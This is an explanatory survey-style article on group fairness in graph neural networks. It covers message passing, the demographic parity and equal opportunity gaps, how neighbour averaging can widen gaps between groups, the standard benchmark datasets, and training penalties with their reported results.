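# Group fairness in graph neural networks: training penalties, edited graphs and fair message passing

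## Graph neural networks, group gaps, and how neighbours can widen them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as people and their friendships, bank clients with similar accounts, or scientific papers and their citations. It predicts something about each member of the network from that member's data and its neighbours' data. Researchers have applied GNNs to credit scoring, recommendation and predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

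In many social networks, people link mostly to others of their own age, race, sex or region. A GNN trained on such a network often gives one of these groups the favourable prediction at a higher rate than another, and the difference can be larger than for a model that doesn't use the links. Research on group fairness measures such differences and tries to narrow them, and for GNNs it has produced training penalties, edits to the links, and new rules for combining neighbours' data.

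### Predicting labels from neighbours

A bank with a few thousand clients can represent them as a graph, where each client is a node and an edge joins two clients whose accounts look alike. Every node has a row of features, such as income and repayment history, and the bank already knows the label, good risk or bad risk, for some clients. Predicting the missing labels is called node classification. A court could set up the same problem with defendants as nodes and edges between people with similar records. Labels are often scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers, with only 20 labelled papers for each of seven subjects.

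A plain neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), would classify each client from that client's own row and leave the edges unused. The model of Kipf and Welling, the graph convolutional network (GCN), uses them through message passing, also called propagation: in every layer each node updates its representation, a row of numbers, by combining those of its neighbours. For node i the update is

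hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼ W / √(dᵢ dⱼ) )

The sum runs over the neighbours of i and i itself. dᵢ is the number of terms in the sum, which is the node's number of edges plus one. W is a matrix of weights adjusted in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without W and σ, the rule is close to plain averaging. If three clients all have edges to one another, so that d is 3 for each, and their values are 2, 4 and 6, each client's new value is (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4. With two layers, each node also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours, two edges away. Another widely used model, the graph attention network (GAT), replaces the fixed factor 1/√(dᵢ dⱼ) with weights that it learns for each edge.

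Written for all nodes at once, the GCN layer is H′ = σ(Â H W), where H has one row per node and Â has entry 1/√(dᵢ dⱼ) if i and j share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise.

### The objective behind the averaging

Stacking many GCN layers works badly. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, pointed out that the influence of other nodes on a given node spreads like a random walk, and that a long enough walk ends up in a distribution that depends on the graph as a whole and no longer on where it started. Their model, APPNP, separates prediction from propagation. An MLP turns each node's own features into a provisional score. The scores then spread along the edges for a number of steps, and at every step a fixed share α of the node's own provisional score comes back in:

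F⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) Â F⁽ᵏ⁾ + α X

Here X holds the MLP's scores, one row per node, and the process starts from F⁽⁰⁾ = X. The spreading steps have no trainable weights, so the model can use many of them without adding parameters. Training backpropagates through these steps, so the MLP learns to produce scores that work well after spreading.

This update rule is also a standard algorithm applied to a particular optimisation problem. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, wrote the problem as follows: over all possible F, minimise

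‖F − X‖² + c · Σ ‖Fᵢ/√dᵢ − Fⱼ/√dⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the edges. The term ‖F − X‖² keeps the result near the input. The sum over edges is small when linked nodes have similar values (after a correction for their numbers of edges), and c sets how much that similarity counts. This is the smoothing objective.

The gradient of the objective is 2(F − X) + 2c(F − ÂF), so a gradient-descent step of size b changes F to (1 − 2b − 2bc)F + 2bX + 2bc·ÂF. Setting b = 1/(2 + 2c) makes the coefficient of F zero, leaving X/(1 + c) + (c/(1 + c))·ÂF. Substituting c = 1/α − 1 then gives αX + (1 − α)ÂF, which is the APPNP update. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) scales the same objective by constants so that the step size is 1, and notes that the objective is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, which the steps approach.

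For example, two clients joined by one edge have provisional scores of 1 and 0, and α is one half, so c = 1. Each d is 2, and multiplying by Â gives both clients the average, 0.5. The update then gives 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·1 = 0.75 for one client and 0.5·0.5 + 0 = 0.25 for the other. The objective falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and another step changes nothing because these scores already minimise it. A smaller α means a larger c, which pulls each client's score more strongly towards its neighbours' scores.

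A GCN layer fits the same framework more loosely. Ma and colleagues showed that its averaging is one gradient step on the smoothing objective, restarted in every layer, and that GAT approximately corresponds to a version in which c varies by node. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (2021) derives the propagation rules of several representative GNNs from one optimisation problem of this type.

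Before the GCN, a common way to use a graph was to add the smoothing term to the training loss as a penalty on differences between linked nodes. Kipf and Welling dropped that penalty because linked nodes need not share a label, but the GCN's layers brought the smoothing back. A designer who wants a GNN to have some property, including fairness, can therefore add a term for it to the loss or build it into the propagation. As it stands, the smoothing objective does not refer to groups.

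### Two gaps between groups

The groups come from a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race, age or region. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, a survey, set out the two measures that most of the GNN literature reports. Write ŷ for the predicted label, y for the true one and s for the group, each 0 or 1. The demographic parity gap is

ΔDP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

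the difference between the groups in the share predicted positive. Some papers write it ΔSP, for statistical parity. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

Suppose the bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay, and the model approves 50 people, including 45 of those 60. In group B, 40 would repay, and the model approves 30 people, including 28 of those 40. The approval rates are 50% and 30%, a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates are 45/60 = 75% and 28/40 = 70%, an equal opportunity gap of 5 percentage points.

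According to Dong and colleagues, equal opportunity is meant to stop a model from turning down qualified people because of their group. But it treats the recorded labels as correct, and if past loan officers or police treated one group more harshly, the labels reflect that treatment. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so in the same example, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B and still have a parity gap of 20 points. With more than two groups, some papers use the largest difference between any pair, and others use the variance of the rates.

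Both definitions count yes-or-no decisions, but a neural network produces probabilities, which a cut-off, usually 0.5, turns into decisions. Comparing the groups' average probabilities gives the soft gap, and comparing their final decisions gives the hard gap. Either gap can be zero while the other is large. Suppose the two members of group A have predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the two members of group B have 0.7 and 0.6. Both averages are 0.65, so the soft gap is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, one of the two people in group A gets a positive decision and both people in group B do, so the hard gap is 50 points. If instead everyone in one group has 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.6, they all get positive decisions, so the hard gap is zero, but the soft gap is 30 points.

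A hard decision is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient-based training no signal. Training methods therefore tend to target the soft gap or something like it, but results tables for node classification usually report the hard gap.

Kariotakis and Konar proved that, for a classifier with two outcomes, the soft gap is at most a constant times the sum of two quantities: the distance between the groups' average representations, scaled by the classifier's weights, and the spread of the representations within the groups. The spread matters because the function that turns scores into probabilities is curved. Suppose two people in one group both score 2 before that step, and two people in another group score 6 and −2. Both groups average 2, but the logistic function gives 0.88 for both people in the first group and about 1.00 and 0.12 in the second, an average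 of 0.56. When the output is a linear function of the representation, as in predicting a quantity, the bound doesn't include the spread, and equal group averages are enough to close the gap.

### How averaging can widen a gap

Whether neighbours widen a group gap depends first on which groups they belong to. Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same group. In *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023) list it as the simplest fairness measure for a graph, one that needs no trained model.

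In a simple example, two groups of equal size have a feature that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. The classifier predicts positive when the feature is above 0. It does so for 69% of the +0.5 group and 31% of the −0.5 group, so the hard gap is 0.38.

Now suppose every node replaces its value with the average of ten independent values, its own included, with eight from its own group and two from the other. The average is centred on 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3 in the +0.5 group and on −0.3 in the other. The centres are closer together, but averaging also shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10 = 0.32. Each centre is therefore nearly one standard deviation from the threshold, up from half of one. The share above 0 rises to 83% in one group and falls to 17% in the other. The gap grows to 0.66 because averaging reduces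 the variation within each group more than it reduces the difference between them.

When six of the ten values come from the node's own group, the gap falls instead, to 0.25. The centres move to ±0.1 and the spread is again 0.32. So "GNNs amplify bias" is too strong as a general statement. Averaging pulls the groups' centres together, but it also reduces the spread within each group, which sharpens the remaining difference. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which effect is larger.

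In this symmetric case, if each node averages k values and a share h of them comes from its own group, the distance between the group centres is multiplied by 2h − 1 and the spread by 1/√k. The gap therefore widens exactly when (2h − 1)²·k is greater than 1. With ten values, this product is 3.6 if eight come from the node's own group and 0.4 if six do, and the break-even share is about 66%. Repeating the step compounds the effect, provided the values in the wider neighbourhood are still independent. After a second round, the gap rises to 0.93 with eight of ten and drops to 0.16 with six of ten.

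The weak assumption is independence, because friends of one person tend to know each other and to resemble each other in ways that group membership does not capture. If the ten averaged values had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the spread would shrink only to 0.53, and the eight-of-ten gap would be 0.43 instead of 0.66. The gap would still be wider than before averaging, but by much less.

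In the same example, the soft and hard gaps move in opposite directions. When a fixed logistic curve turns the values into probabilities, the soft gap falls from about 0.20 to about 0.15 in the eight-of-ten case, while the hard gap rises from 0.38 to 0.66. Both quantities in the bound of Kariotakis and Konar also fall, since the centres are closer and the spread is smaller. Training on the averaged values would usually produce a steeper curve, because they are less noisy, and a steeper curve raises the soft gap towards the hard one. Comparing a GNN with a plain network on soft gaps alone could still give the wrong sign for the difference in their hard gaps.

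### A theorem and a simulation

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, a preprint whose main subject is a propagation rule with a fairness correction built in, proved a general version of this condition. They model the features of the two groups as normal distributions with different centres and the same spread, and they draw the edges at random, with one probability for pairs from the same group and another for mixed pairs. GCN-style averaging then increases their measure of bias whenever

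(ν₁ − ν₂)² · min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

ν₁ − ν₂ is the proportion of the original distance between the centres that remains after averaging, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of values that a node in each group averages. With two equal groups, ν₁ − ν₂ equals 2h − 1, as in the worked example, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ both equal k.

The proof compares the two groups' distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. For normal distributions with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. Averaging multiplies the squared distance by (ν₁ − ν₂)² and divides the variance by ζ, so the divergence grows when (ν₁ − ν₂)²ζ exceeds 1. The theorem's condition is sufficient but, when the groups differ in size, not necessary. Its "bias" is an upper bound on how much the features reveal about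 group membership, which is related to a gap in decisions but is not the same thing.

Jiang and colleagues simulated how GCN-style averaging changes the demographic parity gap. They gave two groups two-dimensional normal features centred on (0, 1) and (1, 0), generated random graphs, and varied the sensitive homophily, edge density, number of nodes and relative size of the groups. The gap generally grew more when homophily was higher, the graph was denser or larger, or the groups were closer in size. A second run, in which one of the two features varied more than the other, gave the same pattern.

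In the worked example, the mix of neighbours that was harmless in a sparse graph widens the gap in a dense one. If the own-group share stays at six in ten but each node averages forty values instead of ten, the centres stay at ±0.1, the spread drops to 0.16, and the gap is 0.47, wider than the 0.38 before averaging. At a fixed density, meaning a fixed probability that any two nodes share an edge, a larger graph has the same effect because each node has more neighbours.

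The effect of balance is less obvious. One of the simulation's settings has 10,000 nodes and an edge probability of one in a thousand, which gives each node about ten edges. Suppose 80% of edges stay within a group. With equal groups, a typical node has eight neighbours from its own group and two from the other, as in the worked example. With a 90/10 split, the formulas of Jiang and colleagues give a member of the small group about one neighbour from its own group and ten from the large one. Members of both groups then average mostly the large group's values, so the difference between the groups almost disappears. With this split, 80% is slightly below chance, since 82% of edges would fall within a group if people linked without regard to group.

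### The usual datasets, and what happens on them

Most measurements in this literature come from six graphs. Dai and Wang (2020) assembled three of them in *Say No to the Discrimination*. Pokec-z and Pokec-n sample users by province from anonymised 2012 data on Pokec, a Slovak social network, and NBA links some 400 basketball players by their Twitter relationships. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) added German, Credit and Bail, which is often called Recidivism. These three began as ordinary tables. Their edges join people with similar records, so the edges tend to repeat information already in the features.

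The sizes, attributes and labels in the table come from *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives sensitive homophily. For German, Bail and Credit, it is a sum of the edge shares that Qian and colleagues list by type. For the other three datasets, it is the figure reported by Jiang and colleagues. The number in brackets is the share expected from group sizes alone if edges formed regardless of group.

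| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Label | Same-group edges (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | Gender | Good or bad credit | 80% (57%) |
| Bail (Recidivism) | 18,876 | 311,870 | Race | Bail or no bail | 52% (50%) |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | Age | Default on payment or not | 96% (84%) |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Region | Working field | 95% (54%) |
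| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Region | Working field | 95% (59%) |
| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | Nationality (US or other) | Salary above the median or not | 72% (61%) |

Papers describe these graphs differently. *FairMILE* (2022) defines the Recidivism label as whether the defendant will commit a violent crime, while others define it as bail or no bail. Jiang and colleagues report exactly twice as many edges for the Pokec and NBA graphs as other papers do, evidently because they count each edge once in each direction.

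In the comparison that started the field, Dai and Wang trained a GCN and an MLP, which sees only each node's own features, on 500 labelled users of Pokec-z. The GCN was more accurate, at 70.2% against 65.3%, but had larger group gaps: 9.9 points against 3.8 for demographic parity, and 9.1 against 2.2 for equal opportunity. They also trained an MLP with added DeepWalk features, which describe each user's position in the network and are computed from random walks along the edges. Its parity gap was 6.9 points, so position in the network brings in part of the group difference even without message passing.

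Two later papers repeated the comparison. The table shows the hard demographic parity gap in percentage points, for the MLP and then for the GCN.

| Dataset | Dai and Wang | Jiang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | | | 7.3 → 36.7 |
| Bail | | | 0.8 → 7.4 |
| Credit | | | 2.3 → 11.5 |
| Pokec-z | 3.8 → 9.9 | 1.6 → 3.3 | 2.8 → 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 → 9.6 | 1.5 → 3.5 | 6.6 → 7.8 |
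| NBA | 6.0 → 7.9 | 22.4 → 23.7 | 4.0 → 2.0 |

The GCN's gap is wider than the MLP's in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but the size of the difference varies between papers. On Pokec-z it is 6.1 points in one paper and about 2 in the other two, and the MLP's own gap on NBA ranges from 4 to 22 points. The papers differ in training data, tuning and the rule for choosing the final model, all of which affect these numbers. Several of the differences between the GCN and the MLP are also within the variation between repeated runs, particularly on NBA, a graph of 403 people.

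Averaging does not explain the result on Bail. Its groups are nearly equal in size, and only 52% of its edges stay within a group, about what chance would give. A node averages about 34 values, including its own, and with that many values the break-even share in the symmetric example is about 59%. Averaging should therefore shrink a group difference in the features, yet the measured gap rises from 0.8 to 7.4 points. Qian and colleagues suggest that edges built from similarity add noise to what the model learns. Homophily is evidently not the only cause of wider gaps, so a low homophily figure is weak evidence that a GNN will be fair on a given graph.

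### Where a method can intervene

Chen and colleagues trace unfairness in GNNs to the graph's structure, the nodes' features, and the way the model aggregates and trains. They sort the remedies by whether they apply before training, during it, or afterwards to the finished representations. For the methods that the literature compares most closely, it is more useful to sort by whether they change the training loss, the graph or the propagation step.

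Some methods leave the graph and the averaging unchanged and add a fairness penalty, a term that grows with the difference between groups, to the training loss. In the ten-value example, this penalty would push the model to rely less on the feature that separates the groups. If that feature also helps predict repayment, the model would lose some accuracy.

Editing the graph changes h and k. If four of the eight own-group values are removed from each average, four of the remaining six come from the node's own group, and the gap falls from 0.66 to 0.32, slightly below its value before any averaging. The removed edges may also have carried information about the label, and the editor has no direct control over how much of that information is lost.

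Fair message passing keeps every edge and changes the averaging rule. One way is to add a fairness term to the smoothing objective and derive the new update from it. In the example, shifting both groups' averages to a common centre after combining the ten values would reduce the gap to zero while keeping each person's position relative to the rest of their own group.

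## Adding the group gap to the training loss

For classification, training usually minimises the cross-entropy: the average, over the labelled nodes, of −log of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

L = L_CE + λ · L_fair

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, L_fair is the penalty, and the constant λ sets how much it counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. A larger λ accepts a higher cross-entropy in exchange for a smaller difference.

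### Measures of the difference

Since the hard gap has no useful gradient, Zeng, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Representation Learning for Heterogeneous Information Networks*, build their penalty from the soft gap. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of a positive label for node i, and groups A and B have n_A and n_B members, the gap is

D = | (1/n_A) Σ pᵢ over A − (1/n_B) Σ pᵢ over B |

Zeng and colleagues square this difference for each class and add up the squares, so with two classes the penalty is 2D². Their equal opportunity version has the same form, but each average covers only people whose true label is the class in question. Dong and colleagues also describe an absolute version, which Jiang and colleagues use inside propagation instead of in the loss. The slope of D is 1 however small the gap, so a large enough λ can close it completely. The slope of 2D² is 4D, which shrinks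 with the gap, so the squared penalty usually leaves a small gap.

Another common penalty is the covariance between the prediction and the sensitive attribute s. *FairITR* (2026), which concerns rules for assigning treatments to individuals, gives the identity that connects it to the soft gap:

Cov(p, s) = P(s = 1) · P(s = 0) · (average p in group 1 − average p in group 0)

The covariance equals the soft gap times a factor set by the group sizes, so it is zero exactly when the gap is zero. The factor is 0.25 for equal groups and about 0.08 on Credit, where the smaller age group makes up about 9% of clients. Most methods square the covariance, so at the same gap and the same λ the penalty is about ten times weaker on Credit than on a balanced dataset.

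Methods often pair a covariance penalty with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the representations. *FairITR* adds the penalty as a safeguard because adversarial training can be unstable. *FairGU* (2026), a method for deleting users' data from a trained GNN, combines the two in the same way.

The soft gap and the covariance compare only averages. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, usually those of the nodes' representations h:

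MMD² = avg k(hᵢ, hⱼ) within A + avg k(hᵢ, hⱼ) within B − 2 · avg k(hᵢ, hⱼ) between A and B

The kernel k measures the similarity of two inputs. It is usually the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the groups have the same distribution, members of different groups are on average as similar as members of the same group, so the three terms cancel.

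MMD can be positive even when the soft gap is zero, because two groups can have the same average probability but different distributions. In the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 in group A and 0.7 and 0.6 in group B. With σ = 0.2, the average similarity is 0.522 within A, 0.941 within B and 0.466 between them, so MMD² = 0.522 + 0.941 − 2 × 0.466 = 0.53.

When σ is very large, MMD² is close to the squared distance between the group averages divided by σ², so it captures little beyond the difference in means. When σ is very small, the kernel gives almost no similarity between different nodes, and the gradient vanishes.

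*FairSplit* (2026), a method for classifiers in general, uses a related kernel measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With linear kernels, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance. With two groups, a Gaussian kernel on the representations and a linear kernel on the group labels, it equals MMD² times 2·(P(s = 0)·P(s = 1))². Covariance and MMD are thus simpler and more detailed versions of the same measure. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares an MMD penalty with a propagation rule that builds in MMD.

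### One gradient step

Suppose group A has two members with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, and group B has two with 0.55 and 0.25. The averages are 0.70 and 0.40, so the soft gap is 0.30. The model computes each probability p by applying the logistic function, whose slope is p(1 − p), to a score called the logit z. Each member's probability has a weight of one half in the group average, so for λ = 1 the gradient of the absolute gap with respect to the logit is p(1 − p)/2 for members of A and −p(1 − p)/2 for members of B. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. The last column shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the penalty alone.

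| Group | Probability | Gradient on the logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.080 | 0.787 |
| A | 0.60 | +0.120 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.55 | −0.124 | 0.580 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.094 | 0.268 |

The probabilities fall for both members of A and rise for both members of B, which shrinks the soft gap to 0.25. The penalty's gradient is largest for probabilities near 0.5. It would be only 0.005 for someone in A with a probability of 0.99, so the penalty acts mostly on borderline cases.

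With a cut-off of 0.5, the hard gap is 50 points before this step and stays there through the third step. On the fourth step, the score of the second member of A drops to 0.48, and the hard gap falls to zero while the soft gap is still 0.11.

Cross-entropy, averaged over the four people, adds a gradient of (p − y)/4 to each person's logit, where y is the true label. Suppose both members of A have label 1 and both members of B have label 0. The combined gradients are then +0.030 and +0.020 in A, and +0.014 and −0.031 in B. Gradient descent therefore makes the model less confident about all three people it had classified correctly. The fourth, the person in B with a probability of 0.55, was misclassified. For that person the cross-entropy gradient outweighs the penalty's, so the probability falls toward the correct label.

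With two equal groups and a penalty on the absolute gap, training lowers the predicted probability p of a positively labelled member of the higher-scoring group whenever p is above 1/(2λ), moving it away from the label. This never happens when λ is 0.5 or less.

### From logits to weights

Training can't adjust each person's logit separately, because the same weights produce all the logits. In a one-layer GCN with no non-linear function before the logit, each node's features are averaged over its neighbours, and the logit is a weighted sum of those averages. The gradient for a weight is the sum, over all nodes, of the node's logit gradient times its average for the feature that weight multiplies.

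If a feature's averaged value is 1 for both members of A and 0 for both members of B, the gradient of the penalty with respect to its weight is 0.080 + 0.120 = 0.200, so one step of size 1 lowers the weight by 0.2. If the value is 1 for all four people, the contributions nearly cancel and the weight rises by less than 0.02.

The penalty lowers the weight of features that differ between the groups after propagation. The lower weight applies to everyone, including a member of B with a high value. The penalty doesn't change the edges or the averaging rule, so the weights still have to counteract any group difference that propagation creates.

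Group membership enters only through L_fair, so the trained model normally doesn't need the sensitive attribute to make predictions, unless it is also an input feature. During training, a parity penalty uses people's groups but not their labels, so it can include unlabelled nodes. An equal opportunity penalty needs both groups and labels.

### Gaps that remain after training

The soft gap can be zero when the hard gap is not, as the pairs 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, 0.6 show. One way to address this is to compare the full distributions of scores. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing classifiers from limited data, uses the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' scores, which is the average distance scores must move to make one group's distribution match the other's. For probabilities, this equals the hard gap averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1. In the example, the distance is 20 points,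 while the soft gap is zero and the hard gap at a cut-off of 0.5 is 50 points. A model can have a small average gap across cut-offs and still have a large one at the cut-off in use, so the final check has to use the model's decisions.

Sampling noise is another source of error. Many models train on batches, small random subsets of the nodes, and estimate the penalty from each batch. A batch of 256 clients from Credit has about 23 from the smaller age group. If probabilities within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, a model with no real gap would show a gap of about 3.5 percentage points in a typical batch, and the penalty would act on that noise. It would also push the prediction for each of the 23 about ten times as hard as the prediction for a client in the larger group, because each group's average is divided by the number of clients in that group.

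Drawing the same number of nodes from each group reduces the spurious gap. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) computes its penalties from 500 sampled nodes per group, which would cut the typical spurious gap in this calculation to about 1 point. Sampling also makes MMD practical to compute. Comparing all pairs of nodes in Pokec-z would take about 4.6 billion kernel evaluations, compared with one million for a sample of 1,000 nodes. But the NBA graph has only 403 players, so the size of its smaller group limits the sample.

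The same noise makes the gap on training nodes differ from the gap on test nodes. Under the same assumptions, a model with exactly equal averages on 250 labelled people per group could easily have a gap of 1 or 2 points in the wider population. A flexible network can make this worse by memorising individual training nodes, then closing the gap by shifting its predictions for those nodes while barely changing them for others. Including unlabelled nodes in a parity penalty reduces this risk.

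### Choosing λ

A value of λ that works well for one penalty can be useless for another. In the four-person example with λ = 1, the absolute gap gives the person with a probability of 0.6 a gradient of 0.12, the squared penalty of Zeng and colleagues gives 0.144, and the squared covariance gives 0.0045. Zeng and colleagues searched λ values from 10 to 100. Their Facebook data has 48 careers. If the groups' shares differed by one percentage point in every career, the squared differences would sum to 0.0048, and a λ of 100 would add about 0.5 to the loss.

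Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, report that their penalty has little effect at low weights. As the weight grows, the gap narrows while accuracy gradually declines. Past a threshold, the gap levels off or widens slightly, which they attribute to the penalty restricting what the model can represent. The threshold was about 2.7 (e¹) on Credit and NBA, and about 20 (e³) on the two Pokec graphs.

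Each candidate penalty weight needs its own training runs, and the rule for choosing among them affects the result. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) uses a GCN to set prices and selects models that keep the group difference below a fixed limit. When the penalty weight was as low as 0.01, the model had difficulty meeting the limit, and the researchers tuned the limit for that setting. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) enforced demographic parity with a 20% tolerance during hyperparameter search. This reduced the performance of some competing methods that may be more accurate without the limit. The same methods could therefore rank differently if each model were selected by accuracy alone.

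When λ is large, a model can also minimize the loss trivially by giving everyone the same prediction. In German, 70% of labels are positive, and a model that predicts 0.7 for everyone has a cross-entropy of 0.61 and no gap. Suppose a more informative model has a cross-entropy of 0.55 and a soft gap of 0.15. Its cross-entropy is 0.06 lower, but the gap adds 0.15λ to its loss, so the constant model has the lower loss for any λ above 0.4.

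A model that labels everyone positive has a parity gap and an equal opportunity gap of exactly zero, so neither of the usual metrics penalises it, as Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairGSE*. On the Credit dataset, they found very high false positive rates (the share of true negatives that a model labels positive) among existing fair GNNs. The rate was close to 100% for FairSIN, which adds information from neighbours in the other group instead of using a penalty. Readers can often spot this problem from accuracy and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a model labels everyone positive, its accuracy equals the share of positives, a, and its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). For a = 0.70, the F1 is 0.8235.

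### What the penalties achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested their penalty by recommending careers to 7,069 Facebook users from the pages they liked, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the true career comes first, one half when it comes second, and so on. The plain GNN scored 0.3341. Among penalised models with at most half the plain GNN's parity gap, the best scored 0.3277, about 2% lower. An adversarial method under the same limit scored 0.3158.

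Wang and colleagues built FairGLite for data in which many people don't disclose their group. A separate graph encoder learns from those who do and predicts the group of the rest, and people whose predicted group is uncertain count for less in the penalty. The penalty is the MMD between the groups' representations plus the squared covariance between each coordinate and the group. Before computing the penalty, the model multiplies each representation by a learned mask that can suppress coordinates. Another loss term keeps enough information to reconstruct the edges. In the tests, the researchers hid the group of 40% of the training and validation nodes.

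*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FairMIB, a less direct method whose loss terms don't measure any difference between groups. FairMIB encodes the features, the edges and the propagated features separately. One term penalizes the information that each encoder keeps about its input, and another rewards representations that help predict a person's label when their group is already known. The final classifier receives the true group during training, so storing the group in the representations doesn't reduce the loss. A third term penalizes differences between the three representations of the same node. Apart from these loss terms, FairMIB reweights the features before propagation.

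The table shows accuracy and the demographic parity gap for an ordinary GCN and then for each fair model, in percent and percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues | Gap, Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues | Gap, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | | | 71.0 → 70.2 | 33.8 → 0.4 |
| Bail | | | 82.6 → 85.6 | 6.9 → 1.2 |
| Credit | 78.1 → 74.3 | 11.7 → 3.5 | 74.0 → 78.6 | 12.5 → 0.4 |
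| Pokec-z | 69.9 → 67.1 | 7.5 → 3.1 | 68.5 → 66.2 | 4.2 → 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 68.9 → 68.9 | 8.4 → 2.3 | 66.2 → 66.4 | 2.8 → 1.1 |
| NBA | 66.8 → 72.3 | 6.3 → 3.2 | | |

The gap narrows in every row, but the effect on accuracy is hard to judge. On Credit, accuracy falls by 3.8 points in one paper and rises by 4.6 in the other, largely because the two GCN baselines differ by 4 points. Labelling every client positive would give an accuracy of about 78%, higher than FairGLite's and almost as high as FairMIB's. The gains on Bail and NBA can't be attributed to the fairness constraint alone, since FairMIB and FairGLite also have more elaborate architectures than a GCN.

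The German result is the weakest. When Liu and colleagues removed any one of three components of FairMIB, accuracy was exactly 70.00 and F1 exactly 82.35 in every run, as if the model had accepted everyone. However, they also report small gaps between groups for these variants, 0.4 to 0.9 points, and accepting everyone would give zero. The full model scored barely higher, at 70.24 and 82.45. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks good risks above bad ones, is 65.6, against 73.5 for the GCN.

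FairMIB's experiments don't isolate which penalty narrows the gap, because each reduced version of the model still had a gap of at most 1.3 points, against 12.5 for the GCN. FairGLite's tests have the same limitation, because one weight controls both the MMD and covariance penalties, and the ablation removes them together.

### Matching more than the average

In regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the soft gap is itself a standard metric. Kariotakis and Konar, for example, measure parity as the largest difference between any two groups' average predictions. Park and Lim designed FnRGNN for regression tasks such as predicting basketball players' minutes per game, and tested whether matching the groups' averages is enough.

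FnRGNN's loss is the mean squared error plus two weighted fairness terms. One is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups' representations. The other compares the groups' predictions by adding the absolute difference in their means, the absolute difference in their variances, and their Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed measure of how far one distribution must be moved to match the other. Outside the loss, the model weights each edge by the similarity of its two nodes and reduces that weight if they belong to different groups. This reduction increases the share of each average that comes from a node's own group, which by itself would tend to preserve group differences.

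Park and Lim then removed parts of the model. The table shows the squared error and the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions, averaged over five runs. Lower is better for both.

| Version | Pokec-z error | Pokec-z distance | Pokec-n error | Pokec-n distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.468 | 0.0206 | 0.484 | 0.0181 |
| Matching averages only | 0.433 | 0.0604 | 0.444 | 0.0240 |
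| No edge reweighting | 0.465 | 0.0053 | 0.442 | 0.0123 |
| No MMD | 0.085 | 0.0112 | 0.079 | 0.0036 |
| Full FnRGNN | 0.062 | 0.0055 | 0.051 | 0.0018 |

On Pokec-z, matching only the averages of the two groups' predictions gave a difference in means of 0.0084, half that of the full model, but a distance between the distributions three times as large. The variances of the two groups' predictions differed by 0.107, against 0.005 for the full model. By the metric that Kariotakis and Konar use, the version that matches only averages would look fairer than the full model.

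Without the edge reweighting, the penalties cut the distance on Pokec-z by about three quarters and left the error almost unchanged. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the reweighting, which is not a penalty. On Pokec-n, most of the reduction in distance also came with the reweighting.

The Wasserstein distance, as Park and Lim define it, can never be smaller than the difference in means, but for the full model on Pokec-z they report a distance of 0.0055 and a difference in means of 0.0171. The two metrics must use different scales or different samples, so the distances can be compared with one another but not with the differences in means.

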